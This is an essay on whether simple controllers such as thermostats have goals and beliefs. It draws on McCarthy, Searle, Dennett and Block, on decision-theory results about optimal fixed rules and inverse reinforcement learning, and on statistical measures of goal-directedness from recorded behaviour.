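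McCarthy doubts that anyone can give a general definition of belief that applies to a machine's states one at a time. He proposes criteria for judging a whole scheme that assigns beliefs to those states. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another and change sensibly as observations come in. Together with the machine's goals, they should explain what it does. If two schemes explain the same amount, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which is why we shouldn't assign beliefs to stones. McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that a solution is the only one, but unless the message is very short, we almost never find a second.

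These criteria don't depend on whether the machine learned or on how complex it is. McCarthy points out that a car is more complex than a thermostat but harder to credit with beliefs.

McCarthy's practical example is the heating in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy thinks this way of talking remains useful even for a program whose complete code we have, because we often can't observe the program's current state, and simulating it along with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.

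The philosopher John Searle argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this must be false. He thinks we say that thermostats perceive things only because we extend our own purposes to our tools.

Searle says that real beliefs have propositional content, meaning that they represent something as being so. They have conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever would make them true. They also have a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it. Beliefs can also be weak, anxious or superstitious. Searle says that the thermostat "is not a candidate" for having beliefs, and acknowledges that he is asserting this rather than arguing for it.

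Searle argues for a related claim, that running a program is never enough for understanding, which also requires causal powers like those of a brain. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols, so skilfully that people outside take the answers for a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese. The argument also applies to learned systems, because a trained network on an ordinary computer is running a program too. Searle would agree that thermostats have no beliefs, and he would deny that training could give a system beliefs.

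McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never ascribed beliefs to telephones and light switches. He ascribed them only to systems for which doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system. You can tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. He compared including thermostats among systems with beliefs to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. In later notes, McCarthy (1983) argued that the number system works better with zero, even though you could object that nobody needs it because people with nothing have nothing to count.

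Some of Searle's requirements are harder to meet than others. Thermostats don't have superstitious beliefs, but frogs probably don't either, and a frog surely catches flies in pursuit of a goal. Conditions of satisfaction seem easier to meet, since the state McCarthy labels "too cold" is correct when the room is below 19°C and mistaken when ice on the sensor triggers it in a warmer room.

But the label may be too strong for the thermostat. Dennett points out that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He then imagines giving it eyes that recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit its internal states, and eventually we would say without embarrassment that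 it had beliefs about the room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" in this progression.

This account is more convincing than Searle's flat denial, and it still explains why we hesitate to say that a simple thermostat has a goal. Dennett himself considers the thermostat about as degenerate a case as one could find. His scale measures how richly a system connects with its surroundings, and engineers could write every improvement in that connection by hand.

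### The observer who knows the rule

Searle's more serious objection is that the difference between things with minds and things without can't depend on the observer. He grants that we would credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, but thinks we would stop once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. If the same is true of goals, then when we call a system goal-directed we are mostly reporting that we don't know how it works, and the rule of thumb reflects only that thermostats are much easier to explain than trained networks.

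The philosopher Robert Nozick put a version of this objection to Dennett. If there were Martians who found us as simple as engineers find thermostats, and who could predict Wall Street particle by particle, we might be believers only from the point of view of less clever observers.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not they care about it. He also imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the phone. From her side of the call, the Earthling learns that her husband is coming home early with his boss for dinner and that she has asked him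 to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the Earthling's success without those calculations looks like magic to him.

On this view, anyone may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett makes this more exact by holding that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, suppose a frame of 900 dots alternates blocks of ten black and ten white, with some dots flipped at random. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the alternating pattern and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, unless there are too many exceptions. Researchers have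 since developed statistical versions of the intentional stance that compare how well different descriptions predict recorded behaviour.

The thermostat passes this test in one respect, because its rule shortens the record of its behavior. A minute-by-minute record of its switch over a year has 525,600 entries, and anyone who knows the rule, the room temperatures and the starting state can recover them all. For a single thermostat whose rule we already know, adding a goal to the description doesn't shorten the record any further.

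The goal becomes useful when we compare different controllers. Some heating systems have no switching points and vary the heat smoothly as the room approaches 20°C. If one of these replaced a standard thermostat, the people in the room might never notice. Someone who knew both rules but not that both keep the room near 20°C would be missing the same sort of thing as the Martians. McCarthy likewise observes that the beliefs he ascribes vary less across possible thermostats than the mechanisms do. So knowing the rule doesn't eliminate the goal, though the goal then adds little to prediction.

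McCarthy also describes observers who know the fundamental law but may still need to attribute goals to others. He imagines robots built from cells in the Game of Life that know the law and starting state of their world. They can simulate its history, but only more slowly than it happens. No shortcut could work for every configuration, because someone could then build a robot that used it to predict its own next action and did something else. McCarthy suggests, while admitting he has no proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others from their purposes and beliefs. If he is right, only an observer outside that world, with enormous computing power, could predict it without attributing goals.

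Dennett's answer will not satisfy anyone who hoped to find exactly one goal in each system. Two people may describe someone's beliefs and desires differently, each predict well overall, and disagree about a crucial case. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about who is right, since both patterns are real. Applied to thermostats, this suggests that "it wants a warm room" and "it wants a warm reading" may be equally good descriptions until somebody interferes with the sensor. There are also mathematical results on how many interpretations the same behaviour allows.

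### Answers from a table

Dennett judges a system by what it does and would do. In his best-known argument against this kind of view, Ned Block imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person throughout the hour, but Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concludes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do and still differ in intelligence.

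Nobody could build Block's table. If a person could sensibly type any of 1,000 things at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ different sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were defining intelligence, and a definition has to cover imaginary cases. That is a fair argument against a definition, but it matters less when we are judging a real machine. Since no real machine could store all those answers, one that converses well for an hour must produce them in some more compact way, though we can't tell which way from its conversation alone.

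Small versions of Block's machine exist. Chess programmers have compiled tables that cover every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from the final positions. A program that consults these tables never turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, and only has to look up where each legal move leads. When the program has a winning position, the intentional stance predicts extremely well that it will win. Someone who shares Block's intuition will say that the search for checkmate took place when the programmers' computers compiled the tables, and that the program now only reads off the results.

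A table for the thermostat is easier still. It needs 82 entries, one for each combination of a whole-degree reading from 0°C to 40°C and the heating being on or off, and it will run the heating exactly as a device that compares each reading with two thresholds would. Dennett has no reason to treat the two devices differently. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires comparing the actual state with a target has to say that only the comparing device has one. Learning doesn't distinguish the two designs, because engineers can fill in a table by hand, and some learning programs store everything they learn in one.

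### When people see goals

People readily attribute goals to things that have none. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Most of the others described the shapes as people, often with the large triangle as a bully chasing the other two.

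The film is awkward for Dennett because a story about a bully describes it more briefly than a list of positions would, yet the large triangle wants nothing. He could reply that the story fails outside the film. If someone put an obstacle in the triangle's path, the triangle wouldn't go around it, because the film-makers had fixed its movements in advance. The pattern is real, but it reflects the film-makers' purposes rather than the triangle's.

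With robots, people are more divided. Marchesi and colleagues, in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), showed people photographs of a childlike robot called iCub doing various tasks and asked them to choose a point on a scale between a mechanical and a mental explanation. The average answer was slightly closer to the mechanical end, but people favored mental explanations for some scenes.

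Neither experiment told some participants that people had written the system's rules and others that it had learned them. An experiment that did so and kept the behaviour identical could test whether people follow the rule of thumb, but not whether they are right to. People can attribute goals to things that have none, as Heider and Simmel's students did when they watched cut-out shapes.

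## What mathematics shows about fixed rules and optimal behaviour

If we write a goal down as a score and work out which policy earns the highest score, the answer is very often a fixed rule. This counts against the rule of thumb, which treats following a fixed rule and pursuing a goal as alternatives. Working out which goal a given rule serves is much harder, because every rule serves some goal unless we restrict what counts as one.

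### The best policy can be a fixed table

The usual setting for this question is a Markov decision process. At each step, a system is in one of finitely many states and takes one of finitely many actions. The current state and action alone determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

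Every finite, discounted Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This has been a textbook result since the 1960s, and the proof is short. Write V(s) for the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If we put two different guesses for V into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the difference between the guesses, so repeating the step makes all guesses converge to the same solution. A policy that takes a maximising action in each state earns V(s) from every state s. Choosing at random between two actions earns an average of their values, which can't exceed the higher one. Remembering the past doesn't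 help, because it has no bearing on what happens next once the current state and action are known.

There are 2⁸², or about 5 × 10²⁴, ways to fill in the 82-entry table that could replace the thermostat's two thresholds. If we score the thermostat for comfort, fuel and wear on the switch, and the next reading depends only on the present reading, the heating and chance, then at least one of these tables scores as well as any policy, including policies that plan, learn or choose at random. The score is the same whether an engineer worked out the entries, a training process found them, or somebody copied them from a network into a decision tree.

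The theorem doesn't make the right table easy to find, and learning may be the only practical way to find it. But even the best way of learning can be a fixed rule, if the rule can take account of everything the system has seen so far. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that an optimal deterministic policy also always exists in a more general setting, where a system may see only part of its surroundings, though the policy may depend on the whole past.

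Randomness becomes useful when a system cannot tell some of its states apart and has no memory of what it has done. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states, two of which look identical. To reach the third state, a system must take one action in the first state and a different action in the second. A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action in both, so it never reaches the third state. A policy that picks its actions at random eventually reaches it with probability 1.

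McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of another such problem, the absent-minded driver. In the original, by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, a driver can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. He scores 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. Always leaving scores 0 and always driving on scores 1, but driving on with probability 2/3 at each exit scores 4/3 on average. If he could remember whether he had passed the first exit, he would always leave at the second and score 4. Randomness helps only because his memory is so limited, so the example gives little reason to think that a random system could have goals and a deterministic one couldn't.

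### When a threshold is the best possible rule

For some problems, the best policy is a threshold rule, which switches action when a measured quantity crosses a fixed value. The best policy can therefore resemble a thermostat's rule, which contains only two numbers, rather than a table with millions of entries.

Suppose you are selling a house and receive one offer a month. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £1 million, regardless of earlier offers. You can accept it or refuse it and wait for the next one, but you can't return to an offer you refused. Money that arrives a month later is worth only 0.9 times as much to you.

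Let x be the value today of refusing and then carrying on in the best way. You should accept any offer above x and refuse any offer below it. Next month, the offer will be below x with probability x, which leaves you with x. With probability 1 − x it will be above x, and such offers average (1 + x)/2. The expected result is therefore x² + (1 − x)(1 + x)/2, which simplifies to (1 + x²)/2. Because that result is a month away, we multiply it by 0.9 to get its value today:

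x = 0.45(1 + x²)

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.627, so the best possible seller accepts £630,000 and refuses £620,000. Just before the first offer arrives, this policy is worth about £700,000. Accepting the first offer, whatever it is, is worth £500,000, and so is holding out for at least £900,000.

A program that makes this one comparison would sell the house exactly as well as one that worked through all the possible futures every month. The two would differ only if circumstances changed. If the discount factor rose to 0.99, the best threshold would rise to about 0.868. The planning program would find the new threshold if given the new discount factor, while the simple one would still accept £630,000.

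The economist Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that a rule with two thresholds can be the best way to manage a shop's stock. The shop pays a fixed charge for every order as well as a price per item, and it loses money both by storing goods and by running short. Under fairly general assumptions about those costs, it should order nothing until its stock falls to a lower level, and then order enough to reach an upper level. The gap between the levels reduces ordering charges by making orders less frequent, much as the thermostat's gap makes it switch less often.

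Dias Ferreira excluded the thermostat from agency because it only compares a reading with a threshold. But even the best possible house-seller only needs to compare each offer with a threshold. Many threshold rules are bad at everything anyone would want, so using a threshold doesn't show that a system has a goal either.

### Working back from a controller to a cost

An engineer can also start with a controller and ask what it would be optimal for. Rudolf Kalman posed this inverse problem in 1964 for linear feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the error.

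Suppose a quantity x should be 0 but drifts away faster the further off it is, like a stick tipping over. A controller adds a correction u, so that x changes at the rate x′ = x + u. If the controller follows the rule u = −kx, then x′ = (1 − k)x, and x shrinks to 0 whenever k is greater than 1. Kalman's question, applied to this system, is whether the rule minimises qx² + ru², added up over all future time, for some choice of q and r. The weight q sets how much being off target counts, and r, which must be positive, sets how much effort counts.

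Suppose the lowest achievable cost starting from x is px². At each moment the best u makes qx² + ru² + 2px(x + u) as small as possible, and that smallest value is 0. Minimising over u gives u = −(p/r)x, so k = p/r. Putting this back into the expression gives

q/r = k² − 2k

With k = 3 the ratio is 3, so the controller is optimal for the cost 3x² + u². With k = 1.5 the ratio is −0.75, which would make being off target a benefit. This second controller still brings x back to 0, but it isn't optimal for any cost of this form with q ≥ 0.

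The controller with k = 1.5 wastes effort. Starting from x = 1, its total effort, measured by adding up u² over time, is 2.25, and its total squared error is 1. The controller with k = 3 uses the same total effort but has a total squared error of only 0.25, because it pushes hard at the start and soon has little left to correct. Anyone who cares about error at all would therefore prefer k = 3 to k = 1.5.

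In this case, the claim that a controller pursues a goal efficiently can be false, so it is worth testing. The test is the same whether an engineer chose k or a program learned it. But a controller that fails may still have a target. With k = 1.5, x returns to 0 after every push, the kind of persistence Nagel looked for. Failing Kalman's test shows only that the controller does not minimise any cost function on the list.

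The result also depends on which cost functions are allowed. The function (u + 1.5x)² is quadratic too, and the controller with k = 1.5 keeps it at exactly 0. Its expansion contains a term in xu, which the original form did not allow. But this function only penalises departures from the rule u = −1.5x, so it does not explain why anyone would follow that rule.

### Every policy maximises something

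The same trick works for any deterministic policy. A utility function can award one point whenever the system does what its policy prescribes and none otherwise, and no other policy can score as well. A thermostat maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does a thermostat wired backwards so that it heats the room only when it is already hot.

Defining goals without reference to the policy doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) studied how to infer a reward from behaviour when the workings of the environment are known. A reward fits if, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those with small values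 and those under which departing from the policy loses a lot of reward. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researcher rather than the behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers systems that may make mistakes. To explain what such a system does, we need both a reward and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. A thermostat might be maximising a reward for keeping the room at 20°C, or minimising a reward for keeping it away from 20°C.

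Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule out the perverse thermostat by choosing the simplest explanation. Three explanations of a system's behaviour are nearly as simple as possible. The system could be rationally maximising a reward for following its own policy, perversely minimising the opposite reward, or just following the policy without any preferences. The explanation we would find reasonable, with some real preferences and some ordinary mistakes, is probably more complicated than any of these. So we need assumptions about preferences or mistakes that we can't get from even a complete record of the behaviour.

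Talk of goals can still be meaningful if we restrict the possible goals before looking at what the system does. Suppose we allow only scores that vary with the room's temperature. The thermostat then fits a score that is highest around 20°C, while a heater on a timer, which ignores the temperature, fits no such score well. Measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness also start from a chosen set of candidate goals. Observing the system in different environments also helps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we can determine a reward function fully only if we know the optimal policy in several environments.

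### Interpreting a machine as an agent

What a system does depends on both its goal and what it takes its surroundings to be like, so McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs and goals together. They assume that time moves in steps, the system has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and we know how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment, not necessarily like the real one, that sometimes emits a success signal the system can't detect. If no policy would be more likely than the system's own to produce at least one success there, we may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting success.

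Every system passes this test for some environment, because every policy is optimal in an environment where success is impossible. A stricter test is whether there is an environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system passes the stricter test exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it. A random policy therefore can't be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, we can construct an environment in which a single departure from the policy makes success impossible.

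This result nearly reverses the rule of thumb, since the systems whose behaviour a goal can specify completely are now the deterministic ones. It doesn't show that thermostats have goals and dice-throwing machines don't, because the environment in the proof only restates the policy, like the points awarded for obeying it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real system's behaviour in this way will rarely be useful.

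McGregor and colleagues draw a different conclusion: behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no distinctive features. Other researchers had proposed ways to tell agents from non-agents by observing their behaviour, assuming that both were already defined. In their second paper, McGregor and colleagues question whether this is possible even in principle. Their doubt is well founded if we may attribute any goal and any belief to a system. It is weaker if some interpretations are better than others, as Dennett held, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations. They suspect that accounting for limited memory and computing power may help.

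Their work also shows that the beliefs we attribute to a system depend closely on the goals we attribute to it. Suppose a system's first step leads to room X nine times out of ten and to room Y otherwise, and the system can't tell the rooms apart. Reaching X counts as a success, but reaching Y does not. Only action A then brings success in X, and only action B does in Y. Since a second success adds nothing, the best policy is always to take action B. An observer who knew only that the system wanted success might think it believed it was in Y, though it is nine times more likely to be in X.

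Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state is hidden. They ask whether an observer can assign a belief, expressed as a set of probabilities, to each of the machine's internal states in a way that meets two conditions. Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new belief must follow from Bayes' theorem, and each action must be the best one given the machine's current belief. They propose that an agent is a machine together with an interpretation that meets these conditions.

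The count in a simple counting machine can consistently be interpreted as a belief, even though the machine contains no probabilities. Suppose a coin is weighted to land on one side two thirds of the time, and the machine has to guess which side. It adds 1 for each head, subtracts 1 for each tail, and guesses heads when the count is positive and tails when it is negative. If the coin was equally likely to be weighted towards heads or tails, a count of 3 corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 in favour of heads. A tail lowers the count to 2 and the odds to 4 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires. If we instead suppose that the coin lands on one side three quarters of the time, a count of 3 means odds of 27 to 1, and nothing in the machine shows which interpretation is right.

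Biehl and Virgo assume that we know the machine's internal workings completely and that its beliefs update exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, which few real systems would do. They also note that their approach does not depend on how the machine came to exist. The counting program written by an engineer and a network that learned to do the same thing would both qualify.

### Whether good control requires a model

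On some accounts, including the one Okasha favours, having a goal requires an inner representation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved roughly that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. If that were true, a good thermostat would have at least part of what those accounts require.

In their setting, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, so it is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two outcomes that occur equally often. The proof assumes that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the regulator responds directly to those states.

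The simplest optimal regulator takes one definite action in each state. If a regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes less spread out by always choosing the action that led to the more common one. It would therefore not be optimal. Any actions that an optimal regulator mixes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without doing worse. Conant and Ashby call this simplest regulator a model of the system. They concede that other optimal regulators are not models, but call them "unnecessarily complex".

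Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which is poor evidence that it has a model. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also have a deterministic policy. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that a regulator that could already see the system's state would not need to reconstruct it. A commenter on Wentworth's post objects to using entropy as the measure of success. If the streets tend to fill with garbage and street-cleaning works only some of the time, a regulator can make the outcome more predictable by doing nothing. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby used "good" to mean only keeping things regular. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means we can learn little about goals from it.

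The strong reading still appears in recent work. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the theorem's sense, but argues that this is no reason to think the thermostat is conscious.

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Information must arrive in two stages, and the regulator must be penalized for whatever it keeps from the first. The later information must also determine which of many tasks the regulator faces, so that any difference in what it should have concluded from the first stage could affect its best action. For example, a scout might have to write the shortest possible report before learning which question the general will ask. To act optimally under these conditions, the regulator must store something equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states.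 Our thermostat always has the same task, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover the thermostat. They call a regulator good if, from some starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable range for ever. An observer can then interpret each of the regulator's internal states as a belief about which conditions the surroundings might be in, and these beliefs will change consistently with what the regulator senses. For instance, when the heating is on, we might interpret the thermostat as believing that the room hasn't yet passed 21°C.

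By Virgo and colleagues' account, even a doorstop counts as a good regulator, though its supposed belief never changes because it has only one internal state. They place many systems between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't claim that every good regulator is interesting, and they hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

### Competence at many goals

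Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about systems that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change over time, and that the system can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The system receives a goal, such as visiting several states in a particular order, and follows a deterministic policy to achieve it. For every goal with up to n successive parts, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

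Given these premises, someone who can only watch the system's choices can work out how its environment behaves. Imagine a robot pushing a door that opens 30% of the time. We ask it to achieve either "the door opens at most r times in 100 pushes" or "the door opens more than r times", and its first move must show which it has chosen. It can't change how often the door opens, so it should choose whichever option is likelier. If r is 10, a competent robot chooses "more than 10", and if r is 50, it chooses "at most 50". It switches when r is around 30, which reveals the probability.

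More exactly, if the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. With n = 10,001 it falls to about 0.007. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the premises, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

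The theorem gives us no reason to think a thermostat has such a model, because a thermostat pursues one target, or a few if it has a dial. We also can't work out the probabilities of different offers from the house-seller's threshold of 0.627, because many sets of probabilities would lead to the same number. Richens and colleagues also prove that when a system's goals concern only the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The system can act perfectly if it knows which action is best, even if it doesn't know how likely that action is to work.

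The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only the system's policy, and they state that it applies however the system was trained or built, although they write in their abstract that agents must have learned their models. A hand-written program that met the same standard would contain the same information, because its programmers would have put it there. Richens and colleagues also caution that a system need not use this information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, just as Block's table of conversations would satisfy someone chatting with it.

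Cifuentes extends the theorem to systems that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit matters because a system that tossed a fair coin between the robot's two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing about the door could be learned from its choices. Below the limit, how the environment works can also be learned from a random policy, though the guaranteed estimates are less precise than those from a deterministic policy.

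## Measuring goal-directedness from recorded behaviour

Any deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, so finding a goal that fits a system doesn't show that the system is goal-directed. Researchers measuring goal-directedness therefore choose the candidate goals first and then check how well those goals predict what the system did. This method is a statistical version of Dennett's intentional stance. Researchers need to know how the system behaves in its surroundings, but not what is inside it or who wrote its rules.

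### Devices against agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A device description links inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' theorem then gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [ P(record | agent) + P(record | device) ]

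The experimenters tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They could steer the triangle along any route, so the test concerned its routes and not anything inside it.

A device responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it (a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible rule tables. In effect, the method estimates the table from the moves recorded so far. When a situation first comes up, the method gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all n times that situation has come up, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 10/13 when n is 9.

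An agent description specifies one balloon as the goal and the best moves towards it from every square. If the first n moves were all among the best, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 10/11 after nine moves. If several moves tie for best, they share that probability.

A description's score is its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole route. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores 1 lower than another gave the route about 2.7 times the probability.

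| Route | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing balloons partway | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling triangle's path favours the device description over the agent description by hundreds of millions to one. The agent description does even worse than random guessing, which would score 34.66 over 25 steps. The straight route favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours the agent description because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident.

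These results depend heavily on which descriptions the experimenters allowed. On the fifth route, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent wins there only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals. An agent that has to keep one goal scores 92.14, and the device wins.

The wall-following result has the same weakness. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so "it wants to avoid walls" could not come out as the best explanation, however well it described the route. But adding that goal might not have changed the result. On open floor nearly every move avoids the walls, so the goal doesn't predict any particular move, while the turning rule predicts a single move each time.

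The list of devices was also short. It left out any device with a move stored for every square, which could follow the straight route perfectly by a fixed rule. When the agent wins the comparison, we learn only that a goal predicts the route better than a short-sighted reflex does.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that admits every device a computer could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. This creates a different problem, because adding a planning program to the goal turns any agent description into a device description. The device description can therefore never score worse by more than the length of that program. They suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But their scheme does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest a penalty on agents to compensate. They accept that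 the answer is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

They put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the chosen value" are about equally simple descriptions. Their example of a clear agent is the policy network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. So a fixed, purely reactive system can be a better candidate for having a goal than a thermostat, because its rule takes much longer to describe than its goal.

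### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing. They start with a utility function. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The resulting set covers every level of skill at pursuing the goal, from hopeless to perfect, and adds as few other assumptions as possible. The score of the system's policy π is

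MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ is any policy in that set, s is what the system observes, and d is the option it chooses from n. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The second logarithm is the score for guessing, so a system that acts at random gets 0. The maximum for each decision is ln n.

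Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single choice like this, the most random policies take each option with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the policy picks the better one. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also says 80%, which requires β = ln 2. The score is then

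0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score ln 2, or about 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. They leave out the minus sign for simplicity, and note that the unsigned score fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident.

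We can score a thermostat in the same way. Suppose it makes one decision, in a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm. Heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone is worth +1, and either mistake is worth −1. A working threshold rule is right every time. The best prediction gives its actions a probability of 1, so the thermostat scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

A heater that is stuck on takes the correct action only when the room is cold. If a prediction gives the correct action a probability of q, the average log of the probability it gives to the heater's actual action is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = ½, which is the same as guessing, so the stuck heater scores 0.

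Both devices are deterministic, and one gets the highest possible score while the other gets the lowest. The mouse that errs a fifth of the time isn't deterministic, and it scores higher than the stuck heater. A neural network trained to switch the heating exactly as the threshold rule does would also score 0.69, because the formula uses no fact about the system except its policy.

### How the score depends on variables and situations

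The stuck heater's score of 0 depends on the goal we chose. If having the heating on is worth +1 and having it off −1, whatever the temperature, the stuck heater scores 0.69 and the working thermostat scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, as long as the set of utility functions is rich enough. They recommend defining the goal only in terms of what the system's actions affect. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would teach us little.

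Another way to exclude such made-up goals is to prefer simple goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) counts a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it rewards only a few of the possible steps. A reward for reaching one square is sparse, unlike a reward for obeying the policy at every step.

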